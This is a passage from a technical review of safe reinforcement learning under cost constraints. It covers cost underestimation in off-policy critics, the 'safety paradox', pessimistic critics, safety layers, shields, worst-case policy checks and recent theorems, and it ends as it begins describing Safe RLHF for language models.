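Off-policy algorithms train on random samples from a replay buffer of past steps, many of them from earlier policies, so the critic has to extrapolate to the actions that the current policy prefers. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) notes that this adds bias and variance to the cost estimate and can lead the agent to misjudge whether it is within its limit. Wu and colleagues found that SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a cost multiplier to the common off-policy algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC), severely underestimates cost. It also did poorly at meeting the limit on a button-pressing task and a hopping-robot task.

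On-policy algorithms have fresher data but discard each batch after using it. Ray and colleagues (2019) observed that standard learners without replay buffers "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them", so they considered memory and learned models of the environment especially promising. The announcement of their benchmark, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrated the aim with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

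A replay buffer only partly solves the problem, because past crashes make up a shrinking share of the stored data as the agent drives safely. If 0.1% of the stored steps are unsafe and the algorithm trains on random batches of 256, 77% of the batches contain no unsafe step. Replaying the unsafe steps more often helps, but it can't add information about hazards that the agent has seldom or never met.

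### The safety paradox

Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, argue that the shortage of violations to learn from gets worse as training succeeds. A safer policy produces fewer violations, so the critic's cost estimates become less accurate, and the policy that relies on them becomes less safe. Rare rewards don't cause this cycle, because an agent that gets better at earning them also collects more examples of them.

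Their analysis uses a critic that predicts how soon a violation will happen,

$$F^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\gamma^{N}\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. The value is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 if the policy never reaches one. With $K$ sampled episodes, they prove that the average relative error is at most

$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma_N}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma_N^2}{\gamma^{\mu_N}},$$

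where $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N$. They then prove that, under further assumptions, a safer policy has a larger $\sigma_N$.

A random walk illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose an agent starts ten steps from a hazard and moves one step towards or away from it at each time step, with $\gamma = 0.97$ and $K = 100$.

| Chance of moving towards the hazard | Mean steps to violation | Standard deviation | Bound on relative error | Actual relative standard error |
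|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 2.7 | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 35 | 520% | 6% |

(Yang and colleagues include a similar example, but their formula makes the variance too large by a factor equal to the distance. The direction of the effect is the same.)

The estimate gets worse as the agent gets safer, but by far less than the bound suggests. The bound is loose partly because its second term doesn't shrink with more episodes. The proof also covers only states from which a violation is eventually certain, so it compares policies that fail early with policies that fail late and leaves out any policy that might avoid the hazard forever.

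A further objection to the paradox is that rarer accidents make it easier to compare the current policy's average cost with a limit of 25, because the absolute error in that average falls even though the relative error rises. For the accident costing 500, the standard error from 100 episodes is 5.0 at a rate of 1 in 100 and 1.6 at 1 in 1,000. However, it gets harder to predict the cost of actions that the policy has stopped taking, and the next update may bring those actions back. The paradox therefore still applies to algorithms that have to judge such changes in advance, which include every method in the previous sections.

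### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, adds an "intrinsic" cost near places where the agent has recently been unsafe. It stores states in which the agent incurred a cost, compressed to fewer dimensions by a random projection. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and calculates

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\xi}{l_i^2 + \xi}},$$

where $l_i$ is the distance to stored state $i$ and $\xi$ is 0.001. An identical state adds 1 to the sum, while a state at distance 0.1 adds only 0.09, so the extra cost is concentrated close to known danger. MICE normalises $c^I$, multiplies it by a weight $\beta$ and adds it to the ordinary cost. The weight rises when the critic has been underestimating and falls when it has been overestimating.

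The idea resembles the cost shaping that Achiam and colleagues recommended for CPO, but it uses a memory instead of a learned predictor. MICE can use either CPO's update or a PID-controlled multiplier.

The method was tested on four navigation and four running tasks, with six seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. On the running tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. It was as safe as Saute and Simmer, two methods designed for zero violations, and earned more reward. On the navigation tasks, it greatly reduced violations and earned similar or better reward than the baselines. Its estimation bias was close to zero.

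In one of their ablations, replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding cost in the right places.

Two details limit the protection against cost drift. The memory holds unsafe states from the previous iteration's policy, so it loses any hazard that the agent avoided in that iteration. This keeps the memory relevant to the current policy, but it doesn't provide the lasting memory that Ray and colleagues had in mind. The formula for $\beta$ also includes a factor of $\gamma^n$ at update $n$, which makes the intrinsic cost fade so that the critic can converge to the true cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor falls to 3% by update 350, about when the ant in the 2017 experiment learned to run and its cost spiked. Code that follows the formula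 literally would do little about a hazard discovered that late.

MICE also can't add a hazard to its memory until the agent has encountered it. For tasks where unsafe samples are too expensive to collect, such as driving, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing datasets. They note that real cost signals may be noisy, whereas those in their experiments were exact.

### Pessimistic critics

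A more common remedy is to deliberately overestimate the cost. While exploring, Zhang and colleagues' 2022 algorithm compares several possible actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. This alone would be risky with a noisy critic, since the lowest prediction is often the most mistaken, so they train the critic to predict higher costs for the current policy's actions than for the cautious actions in the buffer. In four runs on each of two navigation tasks, the method had fewer violations during training than most of the other methods tested. WCSAC, which plans for the worst share of outcomes, was about as safe but earned much less reward.

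Wu and colleagues' method from 2024, CAL, trains several cost critics from different starting weights and uses

$$\hat{Q}_C = \text{mean} + k \times \text{standard deviation}$$

of their predictions. If four critics predict 18, 20, 22 and 28, the mean is 22 and the standard deviation is 3.7. With $k = 0.5$ the estimate is 23.9, which is within a limit of 25, and with $k = 2$ it is 29.5. CAL adds a quadratic penalty that works like the proportional term of a PID controller, to keep the policy from oscillating around the limit. The steadier data then bring the critics closer to agreement, which reduces the safety margin.

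They tried values of $k$ from 0 to 2 on three tasks. Without the margin there were many more violations, and on two of the tasks the policy never settled within its cost limit. A larger $k$ generally lowered the cost, but too large a value also limited the reward.

An advertising platform also tested CAL by using it to bid on behalf of 47,244 advertisers for four weeks, with one policy update a week. The constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment, so the advertisers bore the cost of missed targets. In the fourth week, CAL broke this constraint at a rate of 17.3%, compared with 19.5% for the best rival, and brought in more than twice the payments.

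Disagreement between critics is a useful warning only if some of them have learned to predict high costs. CAL's critics all train on the same data, so if the data contain no accidents, the critics may all predict a cost near zero, and the standard deviation of their predictions will be near zero too. Something like this seems to have happened on a button-pressing task with rare costs, where CAL's estimate, which is meant to be pessimistic, wasn't above the true cost early in training.

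### Limiting exploration with COX-Q

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) combines pessimistic critics with a limit on exploration. Off-policy algorithms can collect data with a different policy from the one they are training. Optimistic exploration shifts the agent's actions towards those that might earn a high reward, which can lead the agent into danger if the shift is unconstrained. The paper's algorithm, COX-Q, uses the reward to choose the direction of the shift where the predicted cost is within its limit. Elsewhere it looks for a direction that doesn't lower the predicted reward or raise the predicted cost.

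COX-Q then limits the length of the shift. If the slack is 4, the predicted cost rises by 10 per unit of shift and the largest allowed shift is 1, the agent shifts by only 0.4. If the predicted cost is already over the limit and the shift would raise it further, the agent doesn't shift at all. COX-Q also shortens the maximum shift when the recently recorded cost is too high.

Each critic predicts a range of possible costs. The algorithm pools these predictions, drops the lowest ones and averages the rest. If the pool is 0, 0, 2, 4, 10 and 20, the average is 6, and dropping the two zeros raises it to 9. But if every prediction is zero, the average stays at zero, so this technique can't reveal a hazard that none of the critics predict.

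On four running tasks with a limit of 5, COX-Q kept its data-collection cost near or below the limit, averaged over ten seeds. In five navigation tasks with a limit of 10, dropping too many predictions slowed learning because costs and rewards were rare, so Li and colleagues turned off the dropping and used a tail estimate of cost instead. Early in training, the critics still underestimated cost, and the agent exceeded its limit both while collecting data and in tests. Cautious exploration relies on these cost predictions, and Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, underestimating them is a bigger obstacle than the way the agent explores.

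They also trained driving policies in a traffic simulator, with one seed per scenario. The table adds up the results for overtaking, an intersection and a T-junction. Crashes include leaving the road.

| Method | Crashes while collecting data | Crashes in 6,000 test episodes | Test episodes that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 5,290 | 288 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
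| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

ORAC, an earlier method with optimistic exploration, uses COX-Q's type of critic here. COX-Q produced the safest final drivers, but CAL had fewer crashes during training in all three scenarios. On these figures, COX-Q is the better choice for a simulator, but if the training crashes were real, 624 extra crashes would be hard to justify. With only one seed, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

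### A second policy that causes violations

Yang and colleagues address the safety paradox by producing violations on purpose. Their method, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), builds on an earlier one from *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023). The earlier method maximises reward where the critic predicts that the policy can stay safe, and minimises predicted danger everywhere else. FDPI adds a second policy, trained to violate the constraint while staying fairly close to the main one. When the critic rates more than 95% of recent states as safe, the second policy starts collecting half of the data.

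The algorithm then weights the second policy's data to match how often the main policy would have produced it. In the best case, this gives a much more precise estimate from the same number of episodes. Suppose an accident with a cost of 500 happens once in 1,000 episodes under the main policy and once in ten under the second. Each accident in the second policy's data then gets a weight of 1/100. Over 100 episodes, the estimated average cost is still 0.5 in expectation, but its standard error is 0.15 instead of 1.6. However, those 100 episodes include ten accidents on average, compared with 0.1 under the main policy.

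Real weights are products of probability ratios over all the steps so far. Yang and colleagues cap the KL divergence between the policies at 5 to keep the weights from collapsing. But at that cap, the logarithm of the weight falls by an average of 5 per step, so after ten steps a typical weight is about $10^{-22}$. Accidents late in an episode therefore have little effect on the cost estimate unless the policies stay much closer than the cap requires.

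The method still worked well in experiments on 14 simulated tasks, with a limit of zero, five seeds and 2 million steps. In most tasks, the buffer contained about ten times as many violations as it did without the second policy. On the four tasks where they checked the critic's errors, the errors were more tightly centred on zero. The next table shows the average cost and reward over the last tenth of training for five of the tasks.

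| Task | Without second policy: cost, reward | With second policy: cost, reward |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.61, 26.5 | 0.09, 25.8 |
| PointPush | 0.78, 19.1 | 0.44, 22.7 |
| Hopper | 2.23, 2,948 | 0.33, 3,119 |
| Walker2d | 0.01, 2,787 | 0.00, 2,620 |
| Humanoid | 0.09, 5,351 | 0.01, 5,270 |

The improvement is clear on PointGoal, but on PointPush the difference in cost is small compared with the variation between seeds. Use of the second policy also has to be limited. Activating it when only half the states looked safe raised the average cost, as did allowing a KL divergence of 10.

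These low costs are evidently those of the main policy, since the buffer contains far more violations than a policy with such costs would produce. If violations make up 1% of a 2-million-step run, the agent has taken 20,000 unsafe steps. At a cost of 0.09 per 1,000-step episode, the main policy would take only 180 over the same number of steps.

The extra violations do no harm in a simulator. Yang and colleagues say that they designed FDPI for simulators and that it doesn't guarantee safety during training. On a real robot, the second policy would, by design, run into the objects or people that the constraint is meant to protect. For learning in the real world, Yang and colleagues suggest adding methods that confine violations to a model of the environment.

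FDPI can therefore train a safer policy before deployment, and perhaps give an online learner a cost critic already trained on some accidents. However, that training covers only accidents the simulator can produce. If the simulated floor is never wet, the second policy can't produce data on what happens when the robot slips.

### The price of pessimism

Overestimating cost loses reward, and the loss can be hard to notice because the run looks safe. ORAC's driver had about as few crashes as COX-Q's when overtaking, but it ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 test episodes. Lowering the threshold for the predicted danger FDPI allows from 0.2 to 0.05 reduced the average reward by about 9% across eight tasks. It also cut the average cost from 1% of unconstrained PPO's to almost zero, which may well be worth the lost reward.

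The effect on exploration is more lasting. If a critic underestimates an action's cost, the agent eventually tries the action and has an accident, which provides the data to correct the error. An overestimate may never be corrected, because the agent avoids the action. For example, if the limit is 25 and the critic predicts 30 for a manoeuvre that really costs 10, the policy may avoid it for the rest of the run. Gao and colleagues see an advantage in this avoidance, because it keeps overestimates from spreading far through the critic.

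The right amount of pessimism depends on how much harm an accident would do in the real world, which can't be inferred from the algorithm's data. A high value of $k$ makes sense for a robot working near people, at least until it has collected enough data to justify agreement between its critics' estimates. In a simulator, the same setting mostly slows learning.

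## Keeping every policy and action within the limit

A pessimistic critic discourages dangerous actions during training, but the agent can still take them. Stricter methods check each action before the agent takes it and replace it if a model predicts a violation, or check a whole policy and run it only if its cost stays within the limit under pessimistic assumptions. These checks can in principle prevent violations from the first episode, but they require a model, data to train one, or a policy already known to be safe in advance.

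### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) proposes a safety layer for systems such as data-centre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must never pass a threshold. The layer sits after the policy network and predicts how the proposed action will change a measured quantity, such as a temperature. If the predicted value is over the limit, the layer substitutes the closest action it predicts to be safe.

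The prediction is linear in the action $a$:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top}a.$$

Here $c(s)$ is the current reading and $c(s')$ the next one. The vector $g(s)$, which comes from a small neural network, describes how sensitive the reading is to each part of the action. For a proposed action $a_0$ and a limit $C$, the closest acceptable action is

$$a^* = a_0 - \kappa\, g(s), \qquad \kappa = \max\left(0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)^{\top}a_0 - C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right).$$

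This is the same kind of projection that PCPO applies to a policy's parameters.

Suppose a room is at 26 °C with a limit of 27 °C, and the agent sets two controls with sensitivities $g = (0.6, 0.8)$. It proposes the action (2, 1), which gives a predicted temperature of 26 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 28 °C. The excess is 1 °C and $g^{\top}g = 1$, so $\kappa = 1$. The layer substitutes (2, 1) − (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2), which gives a predicted temperature of exactly 27 °C. It reduces the second control more because that control has more effect on the temperature.

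The formula assumes that a safe action exists and that at most one limit matters at a time. Dalal and colleagues found the second assumption reasonable for avoiding obstacles, because usually only one obstacle is closest.

The layer was tested on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship, using ten seeds for each. No violations were recorded with the layer. Without it, many episodes ended in a violation, even when the agent was penalised for going near the boundary. The layer also sped up learning by preventing violations, which ended episodes before the agent could collect more reward. However, the plotted violation counts come from an evaluation episode run after each training episode, so they don't directly show what happened during training.

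### How a wrong model defeats the layer

Suppose the true sensitivities in the example are 50% higher, at (0.9, 1.2). The corrected action then heats the room to 27.5 °C, although the layer predicted 27 °C. A wrong sign can be worse, because the correction can turn a safe action into a violation. If the second control actually cools the room and the true sensitivities are (1, −1.2), the original action leads to a safe 26.8 °C, but the corrected action leads to 27.16 °C.

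A model that is accurate for one step can still miss a danger further ahead. A robot moving at 3 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 2.25 m to stop. If it is 1 m from a wall, a model that predicts 0.1 seconds ahead gives a distance of about 0.7 m, so the action is allowed even though a crash is already unavoidable. Dalal and colleagues start corrections early to account for inertia, for example 0.05 from the walls of a corridor of width 1. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a buffer that is wide enough for a slow policy can fail once updates make the agent faster.

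Prediction accuracy on recorded data is also a poor test of the layer. When the training data came from repeating one random action throughout each episode, the model predicted better but the layer worked worse than when the data came from taking a new random action at every step. This is probably because the layer has to evaluate actions the policy hasn't been taking, so varied data matter more than a low average error.

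### A cost allowance for every state

A safety layer of this kind limits the next reading, but most constrained tasks limit the total cost of an episode. Lyapunov functions, a tool from control theory for proving that a system is stable, can turn the limit on total cost into a condition on each state. The Lyapunov function $L(s)$ is an allowance for future cost, which is at most the cost limit $d$ at the start. In every state, the expected cost of the next step plus the discounted allowance afterwards must not exceed the current allowance. A policy that meets this condition can't exceed $d$ on average.

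*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) constructs such functions by linear programming and proves that its method always returns a feasible policy. The proofs cover finite problems with a known model. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, extend the approach to robots. They start from a feasible baseline policy $\pi_B$, which can be the previous policy in the run, and spread its slack evenly over the steps. In the notation used earlier, a new policy $\pi'$ must satisfy

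$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi_B}(s,a)\right] \le (1-\gamma)\left(d - J_C(\pi_B)\right) \quad \text{in every state } s.$$

With a limit of 25, a baseline cost of 15 and a discount factor of 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.1. By the performance-difference identity, the change in cost is 100 times the average cost advantage over the states that the new policy visits. Because the bound of 0.1 holds in every state, the cost can rise by at most 10, whichever states the policy visits. With exact advantages, cost drift therefore can't push the policy over its limit.

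However, the condition can be much stricter than the limit. An action with a cost advantage of 5, in a state the agent reaches once in a thousand episodes, would add very little to the average cost, but the condition does not allow the agent to take it every time it reaches that state. The cost advantages also have to be correct in states that the baseline never visited, where a critic is least reliable.

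Chow and colleagues offer two practical versions. One averages the condition over sampled states and adjusts the policy's parameters. They show that CPO without its line search is a special case of this version. Averaging over the old policy's states gives up the protection against drift, since the new policy may visit other states. The other version keeps a separate condition for each state and enforces it with a safety layer, which uses the gradient of a cost critic as $g$. (The paper prints this correction with a plus sign, which would move the action in the wrong direction.)

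On several simulated tasks with ten seeds, both versions quickly brought the cost below the limit, while the cost under a Lagrangian method hovered around the limit. The safety-layer version often learned faster and had fewer violations. Chow and colleagues say that their methods keep every policy safe if neural network errors are ignored. When those errors cause a violation, a rescue update lowers the cost.

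*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) uses a Lyapunov function to gradually expand the set of states known to be safe and to steer exploration away from danger. Its deep-learning version relaxes the constraint into a penalty to make the problem tractable. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists recent methods that also put a Lyapunov term in the reward. Such a penalty may guide training well, but it can't block a dangerous action.

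### Handing over to a recovery policy

Sometimes small corrections are not enough, and the agent has to stop pursuing its task. A recovery policy is a separate controller that takes over when danger is high and hands back control once the system is safe. Dalal and colleagues describe a similar setup in industry, where an inefficient but conservative controller backs up the main one. The robot arm in *Failure-Aware RL* also had a recovery policy.

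The recovery policy has to take over while recovery is still possible. If it takes over when the robot is moving at 3 m/s and is 2 m from the wall, the robot will crash however well the policy brakes. A fixed trigger distance has the same weakness as a fixed buffer, and a learned trigger has the same problems as any cost critic.

A reliable recovery policy can hide increasingly unsafe behaviour. If the agent isn't penalised when the recovery policy takes over, it may learn to approach hazards more and more often while the measured cost stays at zero. Assigning a small cost to each takeover and logging takeovers separately makes this visible.

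### Shields that adapt to changed conditions

A shield blocks unsafe actions and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. It relies on a model of the system's dynamics, so a change in friction or mass can make it unreliable. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) address this in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* with a shield that updates its model as the agent moves. The shield predicts with a weighted sum of pretrained neural networks and recalculates the weights from recent steps by solving a small least-squares problem, so it can adapt without retraining the networks.

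When the agent is close enough to a hazard for the next step to matter, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. In the simplest case, it gives each action a score of

$$\text{predicted clearance} - 2\Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma$ is an error bound from conformal prediction, a method that sets the bound from the size of past errors. The bound aims to cover 98% of prediction errors. An action with a predicted clearance of 0.30 m passes if $\Gamma$ is 0.08 m, because its score is 0.14. If recent predictions have been poor and $\Gamma$ has risen to 0.16 m, the score is −0.02 and the shield rejects the action. It chooses at random among the best actions that pass. If none pass, it takes the one with the highest score, so it can still execute an action that it predicts to be unsafe.

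The accompanying theorem bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps by $\delta + \bar{\epsilon}(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the failure rate of the error bound and $\bar{\epsilon}$ reflects how often the shield finds no safe action. With $\delta = 0.02$, this allows 20 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode even if the shield always finds a safe action. If the shield finds no safe action on 5% of steps, the theorem allows 69 unsafe steps, well above the usual benchmark limit of 25. Both figures assume that the error bound actually covers 98% of errors.

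The shield did better than this in practice. Kwon and colleagues tested it in eight navigation settings with three seeds each, changing gravity, friction, mass and other properties from episode to episode. The shield, combined with a training objective that discourages high-cost actions, had lower cost rates than the baselines and competitive reward, even though the baselines received the true physical properties as inputs. The combination also performed well under more extreme properties than those in training. The full check ran on 7–29% of steps, and episodes took about 5–45% longer to compute.

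Kwon and colleagues warn of false confidence when the predictor's training data cover extreme conditions poorly. The error bound also adjusts with a delay. When a robot rolls from a dry floor onto ice, the bound at first reflects errors from the dry floor. The researchers recommend using the shield as one of several layers of protection and reporting how often it intervenes.

### Running only policies that pass the worst case

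The other approach checks whole policies. The learner keeps a set of models that are consistent with its data, calculates the highest cost a candidate policy would have under any of them, and uses that cost to limit how often it runs the candidate. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems with finite numbers of states and actions. The method also handles several rewards at once, but the safety argument is the same for a single reward.

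The learner starts with a policy that it knows to be safe, with a known cost $c_0$ below the limit $d$. Let $U$ be the upper bound on the candidate's cost. If $U$ is above the limit, the learner runs the safe policy with probability

$$p = \frac{U - d}{U - c_0}$$

and the candidate otherwise. The average cost is then at most $p\,c_0 + (1-p)\,U$, which equals $d$.

Suppose a delivery robot knows a slow route with an average cost of 0.1 per trip. The cost of a fast route is unknown but must lie between 0 and 1, and the limit is 0.4. The next table assumes that the fast route's true cost and recorded average are both 0.3, and that the learner uses a 99.9% upper confidence bound.

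| Trips on the fast route so far | Upper bound on its cost | Share of trips allowed on it | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 33% | 0.17 |
| 25 | 0.67 | 52% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 78% | 0.26 |
| 400 | 0.39 | 100% | 0.30 |

The robot can try the unknown fast route from the first day because the slow route leaves some slack under the limit. Each trip lowers the upper bound on the fast route's cost, which allows more trips. If that route's true cost were 0.6, the bound would have stayed above 0.4 and the robot would have kept mixing the two routes.

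In tasks with several steps, the learner must also allow for uncertainty about where its actions lead. One example is a task with 20 states, 5 actions and 20 steps per episode, run for 100,000 episodes. If an action has never led to a pit in 100 tries, the paper's formula at 95% confidence still allows for a 72% chance of falling in. After 10,000 such tries, the figure is 7%. This caution protects the agent but makes the method impractical for anything much larger than a small grid.

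Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy in the run stays within its limit. The random choice between the two policies counts as part of the policy, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. Their algorithm's first candidate acts completely at random. If an episode has 20 steps that can each cost 1, the limit is 5 and the safe policy costs 1, the learner has a 21% chance of using the random policy in the first episode, which could then cost as much as 20. A limit at each step, which their method also supports, may be more suitable for a hazard that could destroy a machine.

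### What the 2026 theorems guarantee

Three theoretical results from 2026 use different definitions of "no violation". All assume finite numbers of states and actions, a fixed number $H$ of steps per episode, and the existence of a policy that meets the limit with some slack. The size of that slack strongly affects how long learning takes.

Liu and colleagues ask how many episodes an algorithm needs to find a good policy. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and an allowed error of $\varepsilon$ in total reward, they prove that, up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs about

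$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

episodes. The smaller number applies under relaxed feasibility, where the final policy may exceed its limit by $\varepsilon$. The larger one applies under strict feasibility, where it may not exceed the limit at all, and $\zeta$ is the slack of the safest possible policy. For 20 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\zeta = 4$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers are 3.2 million and 80 million. If $\zeta$ were 1, strict feasibility would take 1.28 billion.

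Both results match known lower bounds, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Under relaxed feasibility, learning with a limit is essentially no harder than learning without one. But the zero-violation guarantee covers only the returned policy, which is a random choice among all the policies in the run. Individual policies may exceed the limit during the run, because the algorithm explores using optimistic cost estimates and its measure of violation lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones.

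Zuo and colleagues bound strong violation instead. Their primal-dual algorithm, FlexDOME, aims to keep the cost below the real limit by a safety margin. The margin starts large and shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/6}$ by episode $t$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The algorithm also uses regularisation to damp oscillations that could otherwise push the cost over the limit. They choose the schedule so that the margin shrinks no faster than the learning errors it has to cover, which keeps total strong violation nearly constant however long the run is. In earlier methods whose final policy provably converges, total strong violation could grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes.

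Because the schedule is slow, the total reward lost compared with the best feasible policy grows as $T^{5/6}$ over $T$ episodes. Halving the average loss per episode therefore takes about 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under the $\sqrt{T}$ growth that some other methods achieve.

A "nearly constant" violation can also be large, because the proof allows a violation of up to $H$ in every episode of an initial period whose length grows at least as fast as $H^9$. Even for the five-step episodes in the experiments, $H^9$ is about 2 million. Zuo and colleagues evidently found the theoretical margin too cautious, because they multiplied it by 0.00001 in their experiments. With this change, FlexDOME kept violations near zero on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, while two other primal-dual methods oscillated and kept adding violations. The experiments therefore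 support the idea of a shrinking margin but don't test the theorem's margin.

Li and colleagues give the strongest guarantee but require the most knowledge. Their loss in performance shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, but it also depends on the slack of the known safe policy, so a safe policy that only just meets its limit is not much use for learning. If the slack falls from 4 to 1, one term in the bound becomes 16 times larger, and compensating takes 256 times as many episodes.

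| Method | Must know beforehand | Guarantee, with high probability |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, strict | Size of the slack | The returned policy is within the limit |
| FlexDOME | Size of the slack | Total strong violation stays nearly constant |
| Li and colleagues | A safe policy and its cost | Every policy in the run is within the limit |

### When no safe policy is known

If people know a safe policy but not its exact cost, the agent can measure the cost by running the policy. In Li and colleagues' version, a safe policy whose expected cost is 4 below the limit in 20-step episodes needs at most about 3,200 episodes of measurement in a run of 100,000, at 95% confidence. The agent stays within the limit during these episodes but learns nothing new about its task.

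If nobody knows a safe policy, the learner has to find one by trial and error. Li and colleagues add an estimation phase that ignores reward and looks for a policy with low cost. It ends once the learner can conclude from the recorded costs, with high confidence, that the average of the policies so far is safely below the limit, and every policy after that is within the limit. Total violation is at most $H$ times the length of this phase, which doesn't depend on how long the run continues afterwards.

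This improves on methods whose violations keep growing, but the estimation phase can be very long. With 20 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and a slack of 4, it could in theory last up to about 20 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case bound, and a real run might finish much sooner. The resulting safe policy is also a random choice among all the policies from the estimation phase, so it is safe on average but will sometimes rerun an early policy that was unsafe.

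In practice, building a safe policy usually makes more sense than searching for one. Li and colleagues suggest a conservative rule-based controller for driving that puts collision avoidance first and keeps to strict speed limits. Demonstrations or a simulator can also supply a starting policy, but somebody then has to check that it is still safe on the real machine.

### Pessimism with neural networks

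Robots and camera images involve too many possible states to list in a table, so the learner needs a model that can generalise and estimate its own uncertainty. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model to require that every policy stay within its cost limit under the worst plausible version of the model. Among the policies that pass, it initially chooses those that lead to situations the model is most uncertain about. After this exploration phase, it pursues reward under the same worst-case cost limit.

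The exploration phase is meant to keep a safe learner from getting stuck. If the best policy lies outside the set that currently passes the check, an agent that only seeks reward may never collect the data that would prove that policy safe. As and colleagues similarly argue that action filters keep the agent safe but can make its exploration arbitrarily poor.

The ideal algorithm is provably safe in every episode with high probability, given a set of safe starting policies, smooth dynamics and a model whose uncertainty is well calibrated. It also provably gets close to the best policy it can safely reach, but the number of exploration episodes the proof requires grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length. An episode of 100 steps contributes a factor of a trillion, so the bound isn't a practical estimate.

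The team tested a version of ActSafe close to the theory on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart. It used Gaussian processes, statistical models that give an uncertainty with each prediction, and explored for ten episodes. ActSafe incurred no cost during learning. A version that planned with the model's average prediction did incur costs, which is good evidence that the pessimism prevented the violations. However, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the less cautious methods.

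For tasks with camera images, ActSafe trains several neural-network models and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. In Safety Gym tasks run with ten seeds, it had far fewer violations than CPO and two other model-based methods, although LAMBDA, one of the model-based methods, earned slightly more reward. On three harder tasks, where the agent rarely earned reward, ActSafe clearly outperformed a version without the exploration phase and exceeded the limit only once.

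The guarantee doesn't hold for this version. As with CAL's cost critics, the models can all make the same wrong prediction, and the worst case among a few models may not be the worst plausible case. The experiments suggest that pessimism with learned models works much better than the theory can explain, but only after the models have been trained on enough data.

### Accidents before the count starts

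These methods get their data from somewhere, and the published violation counts usually leave out that stage.

| Method | Data collected beforehand | How the team collected it |
|---|---|---|
| Dalal and colleagues' safety layer | 1,000 episodes per task | Random actions, stopping at a violation |
| Kwon and colleagues' adaptive shield | 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps | A policy already trained with PPO |
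| ActSafe with camera images | 200,000 steps | A warm-up period with no penalty for unsafe behaviour |

The shield's predictor used a million steps of data, half as many as the training run that followed. For ActSafe, the warm-up was less than 5% of the total data. The comparison is fair because As and colleagues gave the other methods the same warm-up. They describe it as a stand-in for data collection in a controlled or supervised setting.

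That is reasonable if such a setting exists. Dalal and colleagues similarly assume that a real system would switch to its backup controller at a conservative threshold, before any damage occurs. Without a backup or a protected test area, early accidents cause real damage, just as later ones do. ActSafe's warm-up corresponds to 200 episodes of 1,000 steps. If each episode had a cost of 60 and the limit were 25, the warm-up alone would add 7,000 units of cost above the limit.

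## Applying cost limits to language model training

A language model usually does less damage than a robot while it trains, because its outputs only get a score. If it writes dangerous instructions during a run, no user acts on them. Researchers can therefore tolerate more violations during training, as long as the final model is safe. Measuring the cost is the harder problem, since no sensor can detect whether a paragraph is harmful.

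The rest of the framework applies directly to language models. The policy is the language model, an action is the next token, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an episode is one response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which they would prefer. Constrained versions add a cost model, which learns from people's judgements of harmfulness and replaces the sensor.

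### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was an early work to combine RLHF with a cost limit. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer would rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal would rank higher for harmlessness. Workers agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they had to give a single overall preference.

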